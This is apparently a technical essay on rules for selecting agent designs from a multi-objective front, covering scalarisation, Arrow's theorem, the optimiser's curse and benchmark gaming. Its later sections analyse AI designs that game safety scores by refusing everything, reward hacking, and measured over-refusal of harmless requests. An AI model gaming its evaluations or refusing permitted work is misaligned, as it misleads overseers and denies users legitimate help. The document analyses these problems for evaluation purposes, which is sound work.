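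Paparella and colleagues recommend mathematical rules partly because decision makers don't always know how to weigh objectives, and they describe such rules as "consistent, objective, and impartial". The rules are consistent because the same inputs give the same answer. Their impartiality is harder to accept when two standard ways of rescaling the same scores lead to different designs. Paparella and colleagues also note that many papers on search engines and recommender systems don't discuss how they picked a single design, and a stated formula is a clear improvement on that.

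Every one of these rules depends on something that the team has to settle. The table shows which changes can alter the winner.

| Rule | Units of one objective | Zero point or baseline of one objective | Best or worst score in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min on raw scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance to the ideal point, raw scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product of gains | No | Yes | No |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's shares | No | Yes | Yes |
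| Distance to the ideal point, rescaled by range | No | No | Yes |

### Knees

At a knee of the front, a small gain on any objective requires a large loss on another. Researchers have turned this idea into several calculations.

One method draws a straight line between the two ends of the front and picks the design that lies furthest outside it, called the knee. Take three invented designs that score (80, 40), (70, 65) and (50, 85) on capability and safety. At a capability of 70, the line between the outer two passes through a safety score of 55. The middle design scores 65, so it is the knee. With more objectives, the method uses a plane instead of a line.

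Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026) point out in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* that a weighted sum with suitable weights finds the same knee. In the example, the weights must make the two ends tie, so one point of capability is worth 1.5 points of safety. Each end then totals 160, and the middle design totals 170. The knee method therefore also uses an exchange rate, but takes it from the two most extreme designs instead of from the decision maker.

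Extreme designs often gain very little on one objective and lose a lot on another. In AgentBreeder's MMLU run, the most capable design scores 1.2 points higher than the reported design on capability but 30.4 points lower on safety. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp propose replacing such end points with the most extreme designs whose exchange rates between objectives stay below a limit, which someone still has to choose.

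Another family of methods measures the angle that a design makes with its neighbours or with the ends of the front. These methods work only for two objectives. Giovannelli and colleagues describe one version in which the user sets a threshold for how sharp the bend must be. If the threshold is too high, no design qualifies. They also cite an earlier finding that most knee methods return points from the middle of the front whether or not the trade-offs there are steep. Their own method looks for the point that minimizes the largest local exchange rate. It needs the objectives' derivatives, which aren't available for scaffolds made of code and prompts.

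A third approach tries many weights and picks the design that most often has the best weighted sum. On raw GPQA scores for capability and safety, the gamed design wins at 84% of all possible weights. With helpfulness included, the gamed and reported designs each win at about 49%, and the capability-first design wins at 2%.

The other methods don't work on the three GPQA designs. Only two of them are on the capability-safety front, so that front has no middle point. On three objectives, each design is the best at one, so all three are end points and lie on the plane through them. A knee method needs a well-populated front, which a search with costly tests may not provide.

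### Joint success

So far, each rule has taken average scores as its starting point. Averages leave out whether a design succeeds on both objectives in the same task. Yu and colleagues measure this directly. Let $F_n$ be 1 if the code for task $n$ works and 0 otherwise, and let $S_n$ be 1 if it resists the attack. *Joint success* over $M$ tasks is

$$J = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} F_n S_n$$

The two pass rates, $f$ and $s$, limit this figure without determining it:

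$$\max(0,\; f + s - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(f, s)$$

The upper limit applies when every success on the weaker objective is also a success on the stronger one, and the lower limit when the successes overlap as little as possible. A scaffold that writes working code on 21 of 30 tasks and secure code on 22 must do both on at least 13 tasks and at most 21.

Yu and colleagues' results include almost exactly this case. Two of their comparison methods both scored 70.0% on functionality and 73.3% on security, but their joint success rates were 53.3% and 70.0%, a difference of five tasks in 30. The higher rate is the maximum those pass rates allow. Any sum, product, minimum or distance calculated from the two pass rates would be the same for both methods.

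Raising the lower pass rate doesn't always raise joint success either. When Yu and colleagues improved a scaffold for security alone, its security rose from 56.7% to 66.7% and its functionality from 66.7% to 70.0%. Under max-min, that is a 10-point improvement. Joint success stayed at 46.7%, because the scaffold had become more secure on tasks where its code didn't work.

If success on one objective were independent of success on the other, joint success would on average equal the product of the pass rates. For pass rates of 70.0% and 73.3%, the product is 51.3%, which is close to the joint success rate of one of the two methods and far below that of the other. The product of average pass rates can therefore be a poor estimate of joint success.

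For a single pass-or-fail task, the minimum and the product of the two results are both 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise. Max-min and multiplication disagree only because people average each result across tasks before combining the two.

Paparella and colleagues make a related argument for search and recommendation. Their method measures how far a system falls short for each user or query, squares these distances and adds them up. If results are pass-or-fail and the method uses straight-line distance, the sum is the total number of failures across the two objectives, so it contains no more information than the averages. If the distance is instead the larger of the two shortfalls, the sum is the number of tasks that failed at least one objective, which is every task except those that passed both.

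Measuring joint success requires tasks that test both objectives at once. AgentBreeder's scores come from separate tests, so it has no joint success rate. A design has little opportunity to do harm when answering a GPQA question, and no answer to a harmful SaladData request would count as doing the task well. On tasks that test both objectives, a refusal gets no credit, which removes the easiest way to game a safety score. Even so, one of Yu and colleagues' scaffolds recorded a perfect joint score that turned out to be false.

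### Multiplying helpfulness and safety in training

OpenAI multiplies the two scores for each response when it trains models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It aims to make a model as helpful as the safety policy allows, where earlier training had taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for response $i$ is

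$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that seriously violates the policy has a safety score $s_i$ of 0, a fully compliant response has a score of 1, and responses with minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it declines with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores would give a reward of 1 to both a fully helpful but dangerous response and a safe but useless refusal. Multiplying them gives both responses 0. The zeros of these scales are also easier to defend than those of a benchmark, because OpenAI defined a safety score of 0 to mean that nobody should want the response, however helpful it is.

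Multiplying helpfulness by safety for each response before averaging also avoids the problem with averages. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Average helpfulness and average safety are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. Multiplying the scores for each response first gives an average reward of 0, which is right because neither response was any good.

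The reward formula is a little looser than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness within strict safety limits. A fully helpful response with a borderline safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than a fully compliant response with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Only a safety score of 0 works as a hard limit. The reward also depends on the model that grades helpfulness. If that grader scored polite refusals too highly, a model could earn high rewards by politely refusing everything.

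To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the new safety training and one with the older refusal training, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe responses, and reported safety separately. The new version was safer on prompts that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its helpfulness score was more than a point higher. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' responses about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's responses and 87% of the old version's as safe, and found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

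These results support the training method as a whole. They are weak evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the new version also learned from different example responses, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that added them.

### Rules for steering a search

Yu and colleagues compared ways of combining two objectives in a search over coding scaffolds. They varied the *acceptance rule*, which decides whether a new scaffold replaces one the search has kept. Each run started from the same scaffold with the same budget. The scores are percentages of the 30 SecRepoBench tasks in the search set.

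| Acceptance rule | Functional | Secure | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Each objective in turn | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted Tchebycheff | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The Tchebycheff rule did best. Yu and colleagues say this is because it always targets the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, while a weighted sum allows an easy gain on one objective to replace a harder gain on the other.

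The lead in joint success is small, at 23 of 30 tasks (76.7%) to 21 (70.0%). A single run on 30 tasks has a 95% error bar of about 16 points either way. Averaging three runs, as the table does, reduces the error somewhat, but the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. The lead in security is more convincing, at 28 tasks to 22 for the weighted sum.

The rest of the system also contributed more than the rule did. A plain version of the search with the Tchebycheff rule reached a joint success rate of 63.3%. Adding separate procedures for editing tools, skills and control logic raised it to 66.7%, and adding a planner that assembles a workflow for each task raised it to 76.7%. Together, these additions produced joint success on four more tasks, while changing from a weighted sum to Tchebycheff produced it on two more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule alone doesn't explain their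 results.

Yu and colleagues used these rules only to steer the search and made their final picks with max-min. The scaffold from the Tchebycheff search has the best score in every column of this table, so a sum, a product, max-min or distance to the ideal point would all select it.

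## What makes a choice of rule arbitrary

When one design has the best score on every objective, as the scaffold from Yu and colleagues' Tchebycheff search did, no one needs to argue about rules. The three GPQA designs are a harder case, because each wins under some rule that a sensible person could defend. Someone who calls the choice of rule arbitrary here could be making any of three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

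### Three complaints

One complaint is that no fact about GPQA or SaladData determines how many points of safety a point of capability is worth. This applies to every rule that ranks undominated designs against each other, including rules with no visible weights, such as floors and priority orders. The only answer is to use the preference of someone entitled to set that exchange rate. A company choosing its own assistant can state its preference, for example by swing weighting. A headline number in a paper is harder to defend this way because the paper's readers have different preferences.

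Another complaint is that the result depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the units of a score, the worst score in the set, the order in which the search produced the designs, or whether a design lands one question above or below a floor. The team can respond by changing the rule or explaining why that feature matters. A weighted sum avoids most of these problems if the team states its exchange rate in points, such as three SaladData points for one GPQA point, but someone has to choose that rate. Distance to the ideal point, rescaled by range, needs no stated preference, but its result depends on the best and worst scores in the set.

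People also call a choice arbitrary when researchers picked the rule after seeing the results. This complaint is about the researchers' conduct, so it can apply even to a good rule. Rules with many adjustable parts are the most open to this complaint. The Tchebycheff rule, for example, can justify any undominated design if researchers are free to choose the weights. Researchers can avoid the problem by committing to a rule before they see the results.

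### Using only rankings

A team that can't agree on an exchange rate between objectives might compare designs using only how each objective ranks them. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1986, Arrow and Raynaud's *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* took up the corresponding problem in industry, where managers rank many options on criteria that may conflict or have no common measure. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny explain in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that the voting problem translates easily, with criteria in place of voters and options in place of candidates. The premises for AI designs are as follows.

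1. **Rankings only.** The rule uses the order of the designs on each objective and nothing else.
2. **Universality.** It gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
3. **Transitivity.** The answer is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
4. **Unanimity.** If every objective puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
5. **Independence.** The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each objective orders those two.
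6. **No dictator.** No single objective gets its way on every pair regardless of the rest.

With three or more designs, no rule satisfies all six. To prove this for two objectives, suppose three designs rank X, Y, Z on capability and Z, X, Y on safety.

1. Both objectives put X above Y, so the overall ranking must do so too.
2. The objectives disagree about Y and Z. If the rule puts Z above Y, safety has prevailed on that pair. Otherwise Y is at least level with Z, which puts X above Z, and capability has prevailed on X and Z.
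3. Suppose it was capability. By independence, X then beats Z whenever capability puts X above Z and safety puts Z above X, wherever the other designs come.
4. Take any case in which capability puts X above Y. Move Z so that it lies between them on capability and above both on safety. By independence, this can't change how X and Y compare. X beats Z by step 3, and both objectives put Z above Y, so X beats Y. The order of X and Y on safety made no difference.
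5. Similar steps with other designs extend this to every pair, so capability is a dictator. If safety prevailed in step 2, the same argument makes safety the dictator.

Suppose we compare each pair of GPQA designs by voting, with one vote per objective. The capability-first design beats both of the others by two votes to one, and the reported design beats the gamed one by the same margin. This gives a clear ranking but ignores the size of each win. The capability-first design beats the reported one by winning two objectives by six and seven questions, even though it loses the third by 73. Pairwise voting can also fail to produce a ranking. If the gamed design had answered 21 more TruthfulQA questions correctly, it would have overtaken the capability-first design on helpfulness, and the three designs would have beaten one another in a cycle.

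### Which premise to give up

Some teams could accept a dictator. A priority order satisfies the other five premises, and a team can give safety absolute priority over capability without being unfair, because objectives, unlike voters, need not be weighted equally. The drawback, as already seen, is that a difference of one question on the top objective can outweigh all the other objectives.

Universality is also open to challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A rule for weighing moral reasons therefore doesn't need to handle every conceivable ranking. The same is true of a rule that a team applies to one finished table of scores. But Arrow required universality because people choose a voting procedure before they know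 the votes, and a team that commits to a rule before its search doesn't yet know the scores.

The best reply is to reject the first premise, since test scores carry more information than rankings. A rule can treat a lead of 29.2 points differently from a lead of 2.4. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare strengths between people. For designs, that means comparing scores between objectives. Sums, products and max-min all do this, each with its own assumption about the units or zero points of the scales.

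A milder way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to grade each design as excellent, good, acceptable or poor on each objective, then rank designs by their median grade. This meets Arrow's other conditions when the number of objectives is odd and at least three. However, the grades must mean the same thing across objectives. If the standard for "good" differs unpredictably between safety and capability, the grades hold no more usable information than rankings do. The median can also conceal a very bad result, since a design graded excellent, excellent and poor has a median grade of excellent.

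So a team can't avoid comparing its objectives by using rankings. But Bouyssou and colleagues point out that a decision maker can often compare some options directly, and that analysts use those judgements to set a rule's parameters. A buyer who is sure that the reported design is better than the gamed one has already ruled out some exchange rates between objectives. An electorate lacks this advantage, because society has no overall preference to consult before the votes are counted.

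### The optimiser's curse

A team that has settled on an exchange rate still has to apply it to noisy scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen design scores at least as high as the truly best design, and its true value is no higher than the best design's. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best design's error. The best design's error averages zero, so the chosen design's error averages zero or more.

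Here is a worked example. A search produces 200 designs, about as many as one AgentBreeder run, and all of them would get exactly half of an endless supply of yes-or-no items right. The team tests each design on 100 items. The standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. The highest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is 13.7 points here. The winner will therefore score about 64, although it is no better than the other 199. A single design would score that high by luck only about three times in a thousand.

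The table gives the average excess, in points, for designs that are all equally good.

| Number of designs | 100 items | 250 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |

If the team picks a design by the sum of two such scores, each measured on 100 items, the inflation from luck is split between them, and each of the winner's scores is nearly 10 points too high.

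The winning score's expected excess over the design's true value is largest when the designs are equally good. When one design is better, it wins more often, and its score is unbiased, so the excess shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than first reported, because Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had put the expected excess at 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Correlated errors also reduce the excess. Designs usually answer the same items, so a batch of unusually hard questions lowers all their scores and favours none of them.

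Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score sceptically and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then with normal distributions the best estimate for a design that scored $\hat v$ is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat v - \mu)$$

Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. The scores from a large search can provide a rough estimate. Suppose 200 designs are each scored on 100 items, and the scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 7. Their variance is 49, of which noise accounts for 25 and real differences for 24. A top score of 70 then shrinks toward the mean, to about 60. On a single objective, this adjustment doesn't reorder the designs if they were all scored on the same number of items. When objectives are summed, it can change which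 design has the highest total, because scores on the noisier objective shrink more.

Testing the winner on fresh items is a simpler way to correct its reported score. In the example, it would get about 50. But this doesn't improve the choice itself. In Smith and Winkler's case of three options one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen only 73% of the time. The rest of the time, the new test would accurately score a design that isn't the best. A team could retest several finalists and choose again, but it would then need another set of items for the score it publishes.

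Noise comes from the runs as well as the items. Qian, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 20 tasks six times each in *ParetoSaddler*, a search for agent scaffolds with high quality and low cost. On a typical task, the standard deviation between runs was 18.8% of the average quality score and 25.6% of the average cost. Their search therefore runs each new scaffold and its parent several times per task. It then randomly reweights those runs many times and keeps the new scaffold only if the improvement holds in a large enough share of the reweightings. This protects against lucky runs but not against a lucky selection of tasks, because every reweighting uses the same tasks with equal weight.

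### Fixing the rule in advance

The optimiser's curse applies to picking a rule after seeing the results, just as it applies to picking a design. A researcher who tries ten rules and publishes the most flattering result will tend to overstate what the search achieved. Scoring designs on held-out items doesn't prevent this. In the AgentBreeder study, the average safety gain ranges from 24.5% to 117.0% depending on which designs are chosen, and all of these figures come from held-out scores.

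Committing to a rule in advance removes this freedom only if the commitment is specific. The team has to fix the objectives, their units and baselines, the weights or floors, the tie-break, the pool of eligible designs and the items used to compute the scores. A promise to choose "the best balance" leaves nearly all of these open.

A user can commit to a rule early and apply it late. Qian and colleagues let the user state a preference as a weighted sum or a floor, or ask for the whole front, and they make the final selection only when the search budget has run out. Until then, a new scaffold can survive by improving either quality or cost, as long as the other does not get much worse. They have a good reason to wait. A scaffold may look cheap because some of its runs stop too soon, and fixing that fault raises both quality and cost. Under a strict cost rule, the search would reject the fix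 before later changes could bring the cost back down. On held-out tasks from the ClawMark benchmark, their search raised quality from 70.86% to 81.35% and cut the cost per task from $1.17 to $1.01. It also beat a search for quality alone by 7.49 points. This is decent evidence for waiting until the end of a search to apply the preference, though the experiment did not test whether committing to a rule makes published results more honest.

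The main drawback of committing to a rule is that it may select a bad design. A team that had promised to maximise the plain sum of all three GPQA scores would have had to report the gamed design. A sensible compromise is to let the team depart from its rule, provided it publishes the design the rule picked and its reason for choosing another.

Commitment answers only the complaint about hindsight. A one-to-one exchange rate is no better founded for having been written down in January.

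### Reporting the winner under every reasonable rule

A team can also apply many rules and publish the design each one picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the purpose of this kind of sensitivity analysis as finding which information the output depends on. One rule applied to the GPQA designs is the Borda count, a voting method that adds up each design's ranks and picks the design with the lowest total.

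| Rule | Winner on capability and safety | Winner on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | Gamed | Gamed |
| Sum, rescaled by range | Capability-first | Reported |
| Borda count | Capability-first | Capability-first |
| Max-min on raw scores | Capability-first | Capability-first |
| Product, baselines of zero | Gamed | Reported |
| Product, capability baseline of 25 | Capability-first | Reported |
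| Kalai and Smorodinsky, baselines of zero | Gamed | Gamed |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky, capability baseline of 25 | Capability-first | Capability-first |
| Distance to the ideal point, raw | Gamed | Gamed |
| Distance to the ideal point, rescaled by range | Capability-first | Reported |

Counting how many rules pick each design would be misleading, because the rules overlap heavily and anyone could add variants until their favourite came out ahead. The patterns in the table are more useful. The reported design wins only under rules that count helpfulness. Every rule in the table that picks the gamed design measures capability in raw points, without adjusting for guessing or for the narrow range of the scores. The dispute has narrowed from which rule is best to how to read the capability scale, which is easier to discuss.

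Partial preferences can narrow the choice further. *Supporting strategy selection in multiobjective decision problems under uncertainty and hidden requirements* (Neuvonen, Wildemeersch and Vilkkumaa, 2023) cites work by Salo and Hämäläinen on models with incompletely specified weights, which eliminate any option that another beats under all the weights the decision maker would accept. Suppose a buyer of one of the GPQA designs gives no weights and says only that going from the worst score to the best on helpfulness is worth at least as much as going from worst to best on safety. Under an additive model, that eliminates the gamed design. If the buyer adds that the helpfulness improvement is also worth at least as much as going from worst to best on capability, only the reported design is left.

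This approach does more to answer the complaints about exchange rates and irrelevant features than committing to a rule in advance, because readers can see whether either affects the result. But someone still has to decide which rules are reasonable enough to include, and a team that leaves out inconvenient ones can mislead readers almost as easily as before.

### Returning a small set

The remaining option is to show people a few designs instead of picking one. Neuvonen and colleagues argue for this because some requirements are hidden, and people recognise them only when they see a concrete proposal. Their method removes options that perform badly when the model's assumptions change slightly. It then groups the rest by what they would do in practice instead of by their scores, and shows one from each group. They test for robustness before combining fronts from different types of strategy,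 so that a fragile option can't eliminate a robust one that it dominates. They tried the method on strategies for controlling COVID-19 and screening for colorectal cancer. For agents, the equivalent would be to group scaffolds by how they work, which would encourage somebody to read the code before choosing.

Boehmer and Wittmann study sets chosen by scores. They compare three measures of how well a small set $S$ represents a front $A$. *Uniformity* is the smallest distance between any two chosen designs, and higher is better. *Coverage* is the largest distance from any design on the front to the nearest chosen one, and lower is better. Both use the sum of the differences across objectives as the distance. The third measure, *directed coverage*, is their own:

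$$\max_{a \in A}\; \min_{s \in S}\; \sum_i \max(a_i - s_i,\, 0)$$

It counts only the objectives on which the omitted design $a$ beats the chosen design $s$, so it measures what the decision maker loses by not seeing $a$. Lower values are again better.

They then test the measures against five axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** improving a chosen design should not remove it from the set.
- **Split-proofness:** replacing a design with two near-copies should not put both in the set or otherwise disturb it.
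- **Extremism monotonicity:** if a chosen design has the highest or lowest score on an objective, making that score more extreme should not remove it.
- **Standout consistency:** the set should include any design whose smallest lead over another is bigger than any other design's lead over it.
- **Outlier consistency:** a set of two or more should include any design that is further from every other design than those others are from one another.

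| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes |
| Split-proofness | Yes | No | No |
| Extremism monotonicity | Yes | No | No |
| Standout consistency | No | No | Yes |
| Outlier consistency | No | Yes | No |

The failures of monotonicity are the most troubling. Under uniformity or coverage, a design can lose its place by improving, because the improvement makes it more like the others. Boehmer and Wittmann consider the last three axioms more a matter of taste, since each favours a particular aim, such as variety or high scores.

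With two objectives, an algorithm can find the best set efficiently because the designs on a front lie in order from one end to the other. With three objectives, the problem is NP-hard for all three measures, so there is probably no method that stays fast on every large front. This should rarely matter for scaffold searches, since choosing three designs from a front of 20 means checking only 1,140 sets.

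Boehmer and Wittmann also ran the measures on 19 fronts, 13 from standard test problems and six from simulated agents with two objectives. Each measure chose 5%, 10% or 25% of the designs, and the resulting sets clearly differed. Judged by directed coverage, the sets chosen for uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse than the best available. Yet the average total score of the chosen designs differed by only a few percent. The choice of measure therefore affected which trade-offs a decision maker would see much more than how good the designs were overall.

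Picking a representative set therefore also requires a selection rule. That rule can be arbitrary too, but this matters less because the reader still makes the final choice.

The GPQA run also shows a risk of choosing for variety. On all three objectives, the gamed design is an outlier in Boehmer and Wittmann's sense. It is 59.2 points from its nearest neighbour, while the other two designs are 34.4 points apart, so coverage must include it in any set of two. Uniformity and directed coverage both choose the gamed and reported designs, with or without rescaling the scores by range.

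## Gamed scores and why selection rules reward them

A method that keeps outliers will keep a design with an unusually high safety score, regardless of how the design got that score. Most rules that pick a single winner have the same weakness because they use only the scores. To tell whether a high score is real, we need a more exact definition of gaming.

### A definition of gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They study agents that learn to maximise a reward, but the idea carries over to choosing designs. Let $m(x)$ be the measured score of design $x$, averaged over an endless supply of test items of the same kind. Let $v(x)$ be its true value, meaning how well it does what people actually want. The score is *hackable* on a set of designs if the set contains designs $x$ and $y$ with

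$$m(x) > m(y) \quad \text{and} \quad v(x) < v(y)$$

A team that replaced $y$ with $x$ because of the score would end up with a worse design. In that case, $x$ has gamed the score relative to $y$.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, a higher score never means a dirtier house. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, so the score is hackable.

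*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is too strict, and argues that gaming should mean falling below some threshold of true value. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition that came from this work. A score is hackable if it correlates with true value across a reference agent's behaviour, but maximising it leads to a lower true value than that agent already achieves. In a search over scaffolds, the natural reference is the starting scaffold.

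Either way, someone has to define what $v$ includes. AgentBreeder's gamed design refused unfamiliar questions, so it would probably produce few harmful answers. It gamed the safety score only if $v$ also includes the harmless questions it refused.

Hackable scores are hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can behave in any way, including at random, a score is safe from hacking only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as true value does, or if either the score or true value is constant. The same limit applies when considering only behaviour that scores close to the best. Hacking is easier to avoid with a finite list of designs, because the score only has to avoid putting any pair in the wrong order.

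Mixing designs can bring the problem back. Suppose three designs have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and true values of 0, 9 and 10, so the score ranks them correctly. If a router sends 45% of tasks to the worst design and 55% to the best, the mixture has an average score of 1.1 and an average true value of 5.5. It scores higher than the middle design, even though the middle design has a true value of 9.

### Caution, overfitting and luck

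A table of scores can't distinguish gaming from honest caution, overfitting to the search set or luck. Further tests usually can.

| Reason for the high safety score | Same items, run again | Fresh items of the same kind | True value, compared with the starting design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Stays high | Stays high | Lower |
| Honest caution | Stays high | Stays high | Higher |
| Overfitting | Stays high | Falls | Little changed, or lower |
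| Luck | Usually falls | Falls | Little changed |

*Honest caution* means declining requests that people would want the design to decline. To tell it apart from gaming, a team can pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject in similar words. A cautious design refuses the harmful request and usually answers the harmless one, while a design that games the score by refusing everything refuses both.

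*Overfitting* means that the search has fitted the design to particular items. The design may handle those items properly but fail on others, so testing it on new items reveals the overfitting. Reading the outputs helps distinguish overfitting from gaming, because an overfitted coding scaffold writes secure code for the search tasks, while a gamed one may write insecure code that passes the security test.

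Luck is harder to separate from overfitting. Repeating the test removes luck that came from random variation between runs. If the luck came from which items the team happened to choose, only fresh items will reveal it, and the drop in score will look like overfitting. Luck alone can explain a drop no larger than the optimiser's curse predicts. An overfitted design also tends to contain something specific to the search items, which a person can find by reading the design.

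### An assistant that refuses dosage questions

Suppose a team builds a medical assistant and tests its safety with dangerous requests about drug doses. The old version refuses 60% of them. The new version refuses every question about doses and scores 100%.

The team runs the test again and the score is still 100%, so the first result wasn't luck. The score is the same on new requests about other drugs, so the assistant didn't overfit by learning to refuse only questions that named the drugs in the search set. The team then asks harmless questions, such as how many hours to leave between two doses of a child's fever medicine. The assistant refuses those too, so its refusals don't depend on whether a request is dangerous.

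That is strong but not conclusive evidence of gaming, because refusing everything may still be the best policy for an assistant that often gets doses wrong.

Suppose real users ask 1,000 dosage questions, 50 of them dangerous and 950 harmless. The old version answers 20 of the dangerous questions. It answers 900 of the harmless ones correctly and gives the wrong dose for the other 50. In total it gives 900 useful answers and 70 harmful ones, while the new version gives neither. The two versions are equally good if one harmful answer does as much damage as about 13 useful answers do good.

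A public helpline might count a harmful answer as 50 times as important as a useful one. With that weighting, the new version is better and its refusals are appropriate caution. A hospital where pharmacists check every dose might use a factor of 5, and with that weighting the same version, with the same scores, has gamed the test. Deciding whether the assistant gamed the test therefore requires an exchange rate between harm and usefulness, just as choosing between designs on a front does.

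### How often current models refuse harmless questions

A safety test that contains only harmful requests does not penalize a model for refusing harmless ones. Several recent studies measured how often language models refuse harmless requests, and the rates vary widely.

Two medical studies found very few refusals. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found explicit refusal rates between 0 and 0.44%. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them (1.6%). Those ten were mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice, which are quite close to the dosage example.

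By contrast, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the items on five of eight biomedical benchmarks. On two of them, the refusals fell mostly on basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. On a benchmark of rare diseases, the model refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease but answered far more cases of autoimmune disease in adults.

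Results on general tests depend heavily on the test, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found.

| Test | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| HealMed's questions | Four models | 0–0.44% |
| HealthBench-Psych | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| XSTest (older, harmless requests) | Several models | 0.4–2.8% |
| FalseReject (newer, harmless requests) | Several models | 15.2–45.2% |
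| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests) | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% |
| Five biomedical benchmarks | Claude Fable 5 | 8.0–99.4% |

The OR-Bench-Hard figure combines two kinds of refusal. A separate filter run by the model's provider blocked 17.4% of the requests before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the refusals came from the filter, which is not part of the scaffold.

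These figures show that a capable model can refuse a large share of harmless questions in one area and almost none in another. A team that checked only XSTest could easily miss the problem. The figures don't show that any company gamed a safety test. A company may block biology questions on purpose and accept that some harmless ones are refused, which it would consider caution. FalseReject is also deliberately adversarial, so it overstates how often ordinary users are refused.

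### Why selection favours gaming

To raise a safety score honestly, a design has to recognise disguised harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Adding a stock refusal is a much smaller change and can gain more points. AgentBreeder's gamed design scored 46.0 points higher on safety than the reported design and only 5.6 points lower on capability.

The rest of the loss falls on something the search doesn't measure or the selection rule weights lightly, so gaming looks like an excellent trade on the scores that count. If gaming gives a design the highest safety score in the set, no other design can dominate it, and it sits at the safe end of the Pareto front.

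A gamed design stays on the Pareto front when a team adds another objective, such as helpfulness, because it still has the highest safety score. The new objective helps only if the selection rule gives it enough weight or the team uses it to exclude designs.

A gamed score can also remove a better design from the Pareto front. Suppose two designs both score 70 on capability. The safer one scores 80 on safety, while the other has a gamed safety score of 98. The gamed design dominates the safer one, so a search that keeps only undominated designs will discard it.

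A longer search is more likely to produce a design that games the safety test. If one new design in a hundred does so, a run of 200 independent designs has an 87% chance of producing at least one. A search that breeds new designs from those on its front may then produce more like it.

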